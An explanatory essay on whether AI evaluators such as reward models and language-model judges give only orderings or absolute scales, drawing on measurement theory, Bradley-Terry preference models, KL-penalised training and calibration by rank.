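# Do learned evaluators carry absolute scales or only orderings?

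## What order, spacing and zero mean in a score

A learned evaluator is a model trained to judge the outputs of AI systems. Developers use such models to compare systems, to pick one answer out of several, and to provide the reward when they train new models. The verdict is usually a number, such as 7 out of 10 or a reward of −1.3. People tend to treat this number as a measurement, but how far it is one depends on what went into it. The number may indicate only which of two answers is better, or it may also indicate how much better. The scale may or may not have a point that separates acceptable from unacceptable work.

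The research group Epoch AI has scored the same AI models in two ways that show the difference. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that Epoch tested on tasks from its own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first on Epoch's index of benchmark results. People graded the work tasks by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and Astra averaged 65% while Fable averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

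Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch calls a single value meaningless by itself. The scale is a convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get convenient figures. Equal gaps are meant to be comparable, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. But the scale has no maximum and no threshold at which a model becomes good enough for a given job.

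The work standard, by contrast, scores a piece of work by the share of rubric items it meets. The items are those on which Epoch would judge a human employee, and 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained this scale in *We tried to automate Epoch*, when they published an earlier round in October. The leaders of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected such work from a person or sent it back. They also warned that 65% does not mean 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easy items and missed the hard ones.

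The index is meant for comparing gaps between scores but has no pass mark, while the rubric has a pass mark but gaps of doubtful size. The finding that no model passed is therefore more reliable than the 17-point gap between Fable and Astra, because only the gap depends on how many points each rubric item is worth.

### Who gives the numbers, and in answer to what question

Human raters, the oldest evaluators, grade one answer at a time or pick the better of two. A reward model is a network trained on human or AI judgments to give each answer to a prompt one number. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers, and it needs no special training.

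A pairwise comparison picks the better of two answers, while a pointwise score is a number or grade for one answer judged alone. The form of the judgment does not by itself determine whether it gives an ordering or an absolute score. Most reward models return a pointwise number, although the people who supplied their training data made only pairwise choices. Those choices are usually related to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two answers' scores.

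A comparison can also yield an absolute verdict if one side of it is a fixed reference. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional produced, and the headline figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. This comparison works as a pass mark because the professional's work is of a quality a client would pay for.

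Pointwise scores can be much less absolute than they look. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows one criterion, the fluency of a summary, through several papers that used the same benchmark. The benchmark's creators showed human annotators five summaries at once and asked for grades from 1 to 5. Researchers who later used language-model judges on the task asked for a grade from 1 to 3, one to five stars, a number from 1 to 10, a number from 1 to 100, or simply the more fluent of two summaries. Rescaling the grades doesn't make them equivalent, because their definitions differ. The top grade on the three-point scale covers a summary with "few or no errors", while five stars means "perfect fluency", so a summary with one small slip earns full marks on the first scale and perhaps four stars on the second.

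### Scale types and the relabelling test

The standard vocabulary for what order, spacing and zero mean in a score comes from a dispute about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed when they issued a final report in 1940, mainly over what "measurement" meant. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, proposed a resolution in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He counted any assignment of numerals under a consistent rule as measurement, and distinguished kinds of measurement by how much one can change the numbers without losing anything they represent.

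The table gives Stevens's four types. The AI examples come from *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025), which applies the scheme to AI evaluation. The item response model in the third row is a statistical model that infers ability from a pattern of results on test items.

| Scale | Permitted change to the numbers | What survives the change | Statistic it first allows | AI example |
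|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Same or different | Mode | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Order | Median | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Order and the relative size of gaps | Mean | Capability score from an item response model |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | All of that, and ratios of values | Coefficient of variation | Training time, energy use |

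Temperature was Stevens's example of an interval scale. The steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, where each is 18 degrees. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the 2-to-1 ratio does not hold in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

Stevens also gave a test for what kind of scale a score is, based on the score's purpose. If adding a constant to every value does not interfere with that purpose, the score is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing the values does not interfere either, it is not even an interval scale. Someone who uses a reward model only to pick the top answer could cube every reward and still pick the same answer, so they are using the rewards as an ordinal scale.

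In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1959) calls a numerical statement empirically meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change to the numbers. By this rule, "The sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" is meaningful, but "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" is not, because it might be true in one unit and false in another.

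One of Suppes's examples resembles current practice with AI judges. A psychologist has a test whose scores only rank people, and proposes to divide each score by the person's age. Someone who scores 3 at age 7 gets a ratio of 0.43, and someone who scores 7 at age 12 gets 0.58, so the second person comes out ahead. Relabeling the score 3 as 6 keeps the scores in the same order, but it raises the first ratio to 0.86 and puts the first person ahead. Dividing a judge's grade by the length of the answer, to offset a bias toward long answers, would have the same problem if the grades were only ordinal.

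### A lead that depends on the labels

The most common claim in AI evaluation is that one model has a higher average score than another. Suppose a rater grades two models on three prompts, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Model A gets 2, 2 and 5. Model B gets 3, 3 and 2.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original labels | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Model B, original labels | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
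| Model A, new labels | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Model B, new labels | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |

Model A has the higher mean under the original labels. The new labels are 4 for grade 3 and 4.5 for grade 4, with 1, 2 and 5 unchanged. The grades are in the same order and the rater's judgments are the same, but B now has the higher mean. If the grades are ordinal, A's higher mean is not a fact about the models, because it depends on which labels we choose.

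A little algebra shows what the result hangs on. Write u(k) for whatever a grade of k is really worth. Model A's total is 2u(2) + u(5) and model B's is 2u(3) + u(2), so A leads exactly when

u(5) − u(3) > u(3) − u(2).

A leads if the step from grade 3 to grade 5 is worth more than the step from grade 2 to grade 3. You can't tell this from the order of the grades alone, because it depends on their spacing. Converting the grades to a 0–100 scale with the formula 25(x − 1) gives A a mean of 50 and B a mean of 41.7. Any such straight-line conversion keeps A ahead, so an interval scale is enough for comparing means.

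B has the higher median under both sets of labels (3 against 2, then 4 against 2), and it wins on two of the three prompts under both. These results are stable under relabelling, but that doesn't make them relevant to the decision or B the better model. The median and the win count don't reflect how good A's answer to the third prompt was, and a user might care about that answer more than the other two put together.

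Some comparisons of means are safe even with ordinal grades. Suppose each model's grades are sorted from lowest to highest. If one model is at least as high at every position and higher at one or more, it has the higher mean under every order-preserving relabelling. For example, grades of 3, 4 and 5 always have a higher mean than grades of 2, 4 and 4. A's 2, 2, 5 and B's 2, 3, 3 cross, because B is higher at the second position and A is higher at the third. Whenever two lists cross, some relabellings put one model ahead and others put the other ahead.

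People disagree about how strictly to apply the rule, and about averaging ratings in general (Rasch measurement, a family of models that estimates interval scores from ratings, is one response to this dispute). Stevens was milder than many who cite that paper. He noted that most widely used psychological scales were ordinal, that people averaged them anyway, often with fruitful results, and that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. This view is reasonable when one model leads by a lot, but when scores are close, a small distortion of the steps can change which model ranks first.

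Adams, Fagot and Robinson, in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, applied the restriction to the claims made with a statistic rather than to the statistic itself. This also matters for interval scales. If the grades above had equal steps, "A's mean is higher than B's" would be acceptable, but "A's mean is 12.5% higher" would not, because adding 10 to every grade cuts that figure to 2.6%.

Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, raised the deeper objection that any unambiguous statement that fails the test can be rescued by stating the constants it omits. "The sun's mass is greater than 10⁶" fails because its truth depends on the unit, but "the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶ times the mass of a particular standard weight" is true in every unit. The objection seems right, but the rule is still useful because it requires speakers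 to disclose those constants. "This answer scored 70" becomes a definite claim once the speaker adds which judge, prompt and reference answers determine the 70. If nobody can supply those details, rewording can't make the claim definite.

### Four questions inside the word "absolute"

People who ask whether an evaluator's scores are absolute may mean any of four things. Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x.

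- Order: is r(x, y) higher than r(x, z) whenever y is the better answer?
- Comparable gaps: does a difference of 2 stand for the same improvement near the bottom of the scale as near the top?
- A non-arbitrary zero: is there a value that marks some real boundary, such as the quality below which a rater would reject the answer outright?
- Comparability across prompts and raters: does a 7 on a poem mean what a 7 on a piece of code means, and does one rater's 7 mean what another's does?

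Stevens's scale types are cumulative, so a scale in his scheme has a meaningful zero only if it also has order and equal gaps. However, a scale can have a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable without having equal gaps. An exam graded fail, pass, merit and distinction has an order and a firm boundary, even if the step from pass to merit does not equal the step from merit to distinction. The permitted relabellings are the increasing functions that keep the boundary where it is. On a cautious reading, Epoch's rubric is a scale of this sort. Its boundary is at 100%, and subtracting 100 from every score would move it to 0 without losing any information. "Zero" in this sense means any fixed point with a meaning, whatever number it is given.

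Grades on different prompts may not be comparable because they can differ in their starting point or in their unit. In the example of models A and B, if the rater was too generous on the third prompt and both grades there should be 2 lower, A falls from 5 to 3 and B from 2 to 0. The totals drop from 9 and 8 to 7 and 6, and A still leads by 1 because the shift is the same for both models. If instead a step on the first two prompts is worth four times a step on the third, A's total becomes 8 + 8 + 5 = 21 and B's becomes 12 + 12 + 2 = 26, so B leads. Comparing two models on the same prompts therefore requires a common unit but not a common starting point. A pass mark does require a common starting point, because a shift of 2 on one prompt can move an answer across the line.

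Raters also differ in both ways. A rater's severity is how high their bar is compared with other raters judging the same items. A severe rater and a lenient one can agree on the order of twenty answers, and even on the gaps between them, while the lenient rater would accept fifteen and the severe one three.

### Cardinal utility from choices between lotteries

When order alone is not enough, the classic way to get spacing is from choices between gambles, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in the 1940s. Their construction yields a cardinal utility, which carries information about the size of the differences between outcomes as well as their order.

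Suppose a rater prefers an excellent answer to a fair one and a fair one to a wrong one. The rater can choose either the fair answer for certain or a lottery that gives the excellent answer with probability p and the wrong answer otherwise. The rater chooses the lottery when p is near 1 and the fair answer when p is near 0, and is indifferent at some value of p in between. If we set the utility of the wrong answer at 0 and of the excellent answer at 1, the utility of the fair answer is that value of p.

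A rater might be indifferent between a fair answer for certain and a gamble that gives an excellent answer with probability p = 0.8 and a wrong one otherwise. For that rater, the step from wrong to fair is four times the step from fair to excellent. Another rater with the same ranking might be indifferent at p = 0.3, which makes the second step the larger one. The two raters would still make the same choice between any two of the three answers if both were offered for certain.

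The construction works if the rater's preferences meet three conditions. The rater must be able to rank all lotteries without cycles. There must be an indifference point of the kind just described. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion must not reverse the rater's preference between them. Under these conditions, the rater always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

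This utility is an interval scale. Replacing u by au + b, for any a > 0, changes no choice between lotteries, because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. The utilities 0, 0.8 and 1 can become −80, 0 and 20, which makes the fair answer look like the break-even point. They can also become 100, 180 and 200, which makes even the wrong answer look worth having. Each rater's utility also has its own units, and setting everyone's worst answer at 0 and best at 1 would be a decision about how much each rater counts.

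Adding an outside option to the comparison, the choice to reject every answer on offer, fixes a zero. Suppose the first rater finds rejection as good as a lottery with a 0.9 chance of the excellent answer. Rejection then has utility 0.9 and the fair answer has 0.8, so the rater would rather have no answer than the fair one. If rejection had utility 0.5, the rater would take the fair answer. The 0.8 alone doesn't determine which the rater prefers. Setting rejection at 0 also makes ratios of gains over it meaningful, as on Stevens's ratio scale, but the information needed to do this comes from asking about rejection, not from measuring the gaps between answers more finely.

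It remains doubtful whether lottery choices measure preference strength, meaning how much better a rater thinks one answer is than another. A rater who dislikes gambling will demand a high p before accepting the gamble, even if they think the fair answer is only modestly better than the wrong one. The resulting utility correctly predicts that rater's choices under risk, but it combines the value of the answers with the rater's attitude to risk.

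### Which uses need which scale

Picking the best of several answers requires only the order of their scores. In the usual method, best-of-N, a system generates N answers and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the result the same, and the scores need not be comparable across prompts.

Averaging scores or trading one off against another only makes sense if the spacing between scores is meaningful. A developer who combines a helpfulness score h and a safety score s into h + 2s is claiming that one point of safety is worth two of helpfulness, at every level of both. Relabelling either score in a way that keeps only its order may change which answer has the highest total. Spacing also matters when subtracting a penalty for length, and when training a model to maximise its expected reward, because an expectation is an average.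 A model whose answers are brilliant half the time and useless the other half may average higher or lower than one whose answers are consistently in between, depending on how far apart the scores for those answers are.

Accepting or rejecting answers by score requires a zero point, and if one cut-off is used for many prompts, that zero point must be the same for all of them. If a reward model scores three answers 2.1, 0.4 and −0.7, subtracting 5 from each gives −2.9, −4.6 and −5.7. Best-of-N still returns the first answer, the gaps between scores are unchanged, and a Bradley-Terry model assigns the same probabilities to every choice between the answers. But a user who took 0 as the pass mark would accept two answers before the subtraction and none after it.

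## A reward model trained on pairwise choices

Most reward models learn from pairwise choices through the Bradley-Terry model. The raters supply no numbers, so any spacing between scores, or any zero point, must come from the formula that links scores to choices or from how the network generalises.

### From a choice to a training loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A network can more easily output a number of either sign, so Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as e^r, where r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(rᵢ) gives

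P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function. Strengths of 3 and 1 become scores that differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

In reward modelling the items are answers to a prompt x. Call the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all the comparisons. Maximising that product is the same as minimising the average of

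loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin flip. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the end of the answer into one number. Lambert's training code scores both answers, subtracts one score from the other and applies the loss to the difference, so neither score has a target of its own.

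### A separate zero for each prompt

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves in one line what follows from this. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and add it to every score for that prompt. The difference becomes

r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

so every choice probability and the loss stay the same. The constant can be different for each prompt, which makes the zero arbitrary prompt by prompt and not just once for the whole scale.

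Suppose a reward model scores two poems 2.0 and 1.0, and two programs, written for another prompt, 0.5 and −1.5. It predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first poem and 88% the first program. Both poems score above both programs. Subtracting 3 from both poems' scores puts them at −1.0 and −2.0, below the better program, but leaves both predictions unchanged. By Suppes's rule, "the second poem scored higher than the first program" is therefore not a meaningful statement given these data.

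The overall level of a trained network's scores on a prompt need not be random, because the same weights score every prompt. If raters consistently mark down factual errors, the network may learn to give a lower score to any answer with an error, and a prompt whose answers are all wrong may get low scores throughout. Raw scores could therefore be useful for comparing answers to different prompts. But comparisons within a prompt cannot be used to check or correct the overall level, so a developer who wants one cut-off for all prompts needs other data to check it.

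Comparing answers to different prompts would tie the prompts' reward levels together, leaving a single arbitrary constant for the whole scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that nothing in the model restricts comparisons to one prompt. Their reason for mixing prompts is label accuracy, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and raters label large differences more accurately. In their worked example, quadrupling the variance of answer quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. However, raters would face a stranger question, such as whether a limerick is a better response to its prompt than a program is to a different one.

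### Spacing from rates of agreement

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds of preferring one to the other. A 73% preference corresponds to a gap of 1, 88% to a gap of 2, and 99% to a gap of 4.6. The spacing therefore depends on both how often each answer is chosen and the formula that converts those frequencies into gaps.

The formula rests on an assumption about noise. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each answer has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. The result is Bradley-Terry if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which the preference probability is Φ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

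The table shows the gaps that the same rates of agreement imply under both assumptions, with the gap at 73% as the unit. The last column uses a third, deliberately crude assumption that the difference in bias is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range.

| Raters who prefer the better answer | Logistic noise (Bradley-Terry) | Normal noise (Thurstone) | Evenly spread noise |
|---|---|---|---|
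| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The columns give the same order and nearly the same spacing when raters are divided, but the spacing differs when raters are almost unanimous. The gap for a 99% preference is 4.6 times as large as the gap for a 73% preference under one assumption and 3.8 times as large under the other, although the votes are identical.

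Votes can in principle show which assumption is right, because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry predicts that 88% will prefer A to C, and Thurstone's model predicts 89%. Telling these two predictions apart would take several thousand votes on a single pair. Evenly spread noise would give 96%, which a few dozen votes could rule out.

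There may also be no set of scores that fits the votes. Suppose only 60% prefer A to C. The first two results imply a gap of 2 between A and C, but the third implies a gap of 0.4. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores reproducing the frequencies exist only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and that they are then unique up to an added constant. Bradley-Terry training returns scores whether or not this condition holds. With equal numbers of votes on the three pairs here, the best fit predicts 61%, 61% and 72%, while the actual frequencies are 73%, 73% and 60%.

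Passing the test does not prove that the scores measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that raters who habitually favour a familiar format or a concise answer can produce choices that Bradley-Terry scores fit perfectly. The scores then reflect the raters' habits as well as their judgment, and can rank the worse answer higher.

A more basic reason to doubt that these gaps measure preference strength is that they reflect how reliably raters choose one answer over another, not how much better the answer is. If two copies of an essay differ only in one misspelled word, nearly every rater will pick the clean copy, so the gap will be 4.6 or more. If one essay is far better argued than another, but in a way that many raters miss, perhaps 60% will pick it, which gives a gap of 0.4. If asked what they would pay for the better essay in each pair, raters might well name a higher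 price in the second case. Bradley-Terry gaps can measure preference strength only if the noise is equally large for every pair, including pairs that differ in a trivial but obvious way.

### When each pair gets one vote

The examples so far have assumed known frequencies, and leaderboards nearly meet that assumption. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward-model data, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 votes. But the number of votes needed to estimate N separate scores from random comparisons grows at least as fast as N log N.

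When a pair receives only one vote, there is no choice frequency to convert into a score gap. The loss for that comparison keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap fits best. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and never reaches zero. A network flexible enough to fit every label would therefore keep widening the gaps for as long as training continued, and their size would partly depend on when the developers stopped. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

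More votes on the same pair don't help if they all agree, because ten out of ten also implies an infinite gap. With a hundred votes, 98 to 2 gives a gap of 3.9, 99 to 1 gives 4.6, and 100 to 0 gives no finite gap. Small errors in a frequency matter far more at this end of the scale. A change from 73% to 73.5% moves the gap by 0.03, while a change from 99% to 99.5% moves it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network's score differences converge to the true ones as data accumulate, but their error bound has the same sensitivity. It contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 5 at a preference probability of 73% and about 100 at 99%. They advise comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

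In practice, score gaps stay finite because the network pools similar pairs. If answers with a worked example beat answers without one in 73% of many different comparisons, the network can learn that a worked example adds about 1 to the score. That frequency is taken across pairs, so the spacing between scores depends on which pairs the network represents as similar. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) say in *ResponseRank* that in standard training each binary choice gives only the direction of a preference, so the model has to infer its strength entirely by generalising between comparisons.

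Their own method also uses how long raters took to choose, which can be recorded without asking them anything extra. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Because some raters are quicker than others, the method compares response times only within a group, such as the comparisons made by one rater. It ranks the comparisons in each group by speed and trains the network to give faster choices larger score gaps. If a group contains only one comparison, the training loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations with known true values and simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% as much data.

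Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a model has learned spacing. It is the correlation, across random pairs of items, between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. A model can order every pair correctly and still score poorly. The true gaps are known only in simulations, so elsewhere researchers can only approximate the measure.

### Disagreement that looks like near-equality

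Raters may split 60/40 because two answers are almost identical and they are close to guessing. They may also split 60/40 between a gentle reply and a blunt one because 60% strongly prefer the gentle reply and 40% just as strongly prefer the blunt one. Bradley-Terry assigns a gap of 0.4 in both cases, because it can represent a divided vote only as a smaller gap.

Fang, Han and colleagues observed this effect in trained models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). They used datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, and trained one Bradley-Terry model on the share of votes for each answer and another on the majority verdict alone. The model trained on vote shares produced smaller gaps. Training on only the majority verdict restores large gaps by hiding the disagreement among annotators.

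A richer model can give each answer two numbers, a mean reward r and a spread s that reflects how much raters differ about it. The probability of preferring answer 1 is then

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ).

This is Thurstone's model with a spread that varies from answer to answer. It can describe both cases above, but pairwise votes aren't enough to determine which description is correct. If the means are 2 and 1 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the denominator is 1 and 84% of raters prefer the first answer. Multiplying all four numbers by 10 gives the same 84%, and so does adding any constant to both means. Fang and colleagues prove that pairs alone determine neither the level of the rewards nor the joint scale of rewards and spreads. Plain Bradley-Terry avoids the scale problem only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

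Their remedy is to ask two further questions about single answers: whether the answer clears a low bar τ₁, and whether it clears a high bar τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the values of the standard normal distribution that correspond to the two pass rates, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With the bars at 0 and 1, if 69% of raters pass an answer at the low bar and 31% at the high one, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the mean is 0.5 and the spread is 1. If the pass rates for another answer are 98% and 2%, the mean is again 0.5 but the spread is only 0.24. We can therefore tell, without having raters compare the two answers, that they are equally good on average and that raters disagree roughly four times as much about the first.

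The bars fix a zero and a unit mathematically, but in the experiments that zero did not mark a standard of acceptability. Existing datasets rarely include labels of this kind, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of an external reward model or a language-model judge. They centred the scores and placed the bars at a low and a high quantile. An answer therefore cleared the high bar if it scored above most other answers in the training set, whether or not anyone would have accepted it. If the external reward model learned only from comparisons within prompts, its score levels across prompts also have the weakness already described.

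Even these coarse labels improved the ordering of answers. A three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the MultiPref dataset and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. Its accuracy was 71.7% with Bradley-Terry on vote shares, 73.2% with the two-number model without bars, and 82.1% with the best version with bars. Gains elsewhere were less consistent. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the versions with bars scored 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Part of the improvement may come from the knowledge of the stronger models that supplied the labels.

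The estimated spread also helped in choosing among answers. Fang and colleagues ran best-of-N with a score that subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean. A separate, larger reward model scored the selected answers higher than those selected without the penalty. This penalty can't be applied to a Bradley-Terry score, because that score combines quality and disagreement in one number.

### When order is enough

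Sun and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to help produce good ones, so doubts about the spacing of its scores would be harmless. They call this requirement order consistency. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. Then r̂ must put any two answers in the same order as r does, which means that r̂ = h(r) for some strictly increasing function h. The choice probabilities that r̂ implies may be wrong, but the best answer under r̂ is still the best answer under r.

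Developers therefore don't need Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two training examples, a winner and a loser, and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost. The reward is the classifier's logit, its raw output before conversion to a probability. The researchers compared this approach with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, with six base language models and two datasets, and present it as a workable and more flexible alternative.

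The classifier's score has a natural zero, where an answer is as likely to win as to lose, but that zero is relative to the competing answers. If every answer to a prompt is unusable, half still win their comparisons, and the less bad ones score above zero.

The usual test of a reward model has the same limits. It measures pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) notes that this statistic depends on the sign of each score gap but not on its size. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

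The order-consistency argument is correct for best-of-N, and Sun and colleagues mention sampling-based optimisation as a setting where it holds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses the rewards to change the language model, usually adds a penalty that makes the argument fail.

### Training with a penalty for drift

In this kind of training, developers want the model to earn more reward without straying far from a reference model, usually the version they had before this stage. One reason is that the reward model is most reliable on the kinds of answers it saw in training. The objective for each prompt is

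average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each answer, and π_ref is the reference model's probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. Zhao derives the policy that maximises this objective by setting its derivative to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. The result is

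π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one.

Take three answers that the reference model gives equally often, and set β to 1.

| Rewards | Probability of worst | Probability of middle | Probability of best | Best-of-N picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | best |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | best |
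| 10, 11, 12 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | best |

(The last column assumes that the best answer is among the N.)

The first two rows have the same order, so they are equally good under order consistency, but they produce different policies. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the model gives a less than ideal answer about 6% of the time, compared with a third of the time for 0, 1 and 2. Its KL divergence from the reference is also three times as large, at 0.82 instead of 0.27. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies each term by e^10 and Z(x) cancels that factor.

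The spacing between rewards can change which answer the trained model gives most often. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives the worst answer 90% of the time, the middle one 9% and the best one 1%. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the trained model still gives the worst answer 74% of the time. With rewards of 0, 1 and 6, it gives the best answer 78% of the time. The best answer overtakes the worst only when the gap between their rewards is more than β × ln 90, or about 4.5β. The penalty trades reward against likelihood under the reference model, which requires reward gaps whose sizes can be compared.

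Multiplying all the rewards by 2 has the same effect as halving β, so the unit doesn't matter if developers tune β anyway. But tuning β can't change the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. No value of β makes rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 4, because the gap between middle and best equals the gap between worst and middle in the first set but is three times as large in the second. A single β also can't correct for a unit that varies from prompt to prompt. If raters agree more about code than about poetry, the same improvement will produce a larger reward gap on code, and training will push the model harder there. Order is again enough only as β approaches zero, because the policy then puts all its weight on the top answer.

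The arbitrary zero does no damage to this objective. *Direct Preference Optimization*, the 2023 paper that introduced a popular method of the same name, relies on that fact. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two answers to that prompt. Developers can therefore put the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that rewards differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy, and concludes that recovering any one of them is enough.

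Under this objective, subtracting 100 from every reward gives the same policy, so the trained model comes out the same whether the three answers are all excellent or all useless. That difference would matter only if there were another option with a reward of its own, such as declining to answer.

### Scores and ranks that vary by prompt

If the spacing of rewards affects training, it matters whether that spacing is consistent across prompts. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined this in a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. For each of ten random test prompts, they generated 100 answers with the reference model and plotted each answer's score against its rank. The relation differed between prompts, so the same rise in score can move an answer past many competitors on one prompt and few on another.

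Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration, meaning a departure from a straight line between score and rank. The finding is narrower than the word suggests. Answers to an easy factual question may be similar in quality, with a few much worse, while answers to an open question are spread out. An accurate interval scale would then also produce curves that vary by prompt. The plot rules out treating a score difference as a fixed change in rank, but it can't show whether the scores or the ranks are closer to the real differences in quality. Ten prompts are also a small sample.

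Their calibration step replaces the reward model's scores with ranks, which discards the spacing between scores. For each training prompt, they draw K answers from the reference model (K = 100 in the experiments) and score them. An answer's new reward is the share of those K answers it beats, with ties counting one half. Suppose four reference answers score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on one prompt, and −3, 0, 2 and 8 on another. An answer that scores 1.25 on the first prompt and one that scores 5 on the second each beat three of the four, so both get 0.75. Applying any increasing transformation to the original scores leaves the new rewards unchanged.

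If ties are negligible, the rewards for the reference model's answers to each prompt are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so all prompts have the same distribution of rewards. The estimate from 100 samples is fairly rough. The paper's error bound gives a 95% chance that all the estimated shares for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values.

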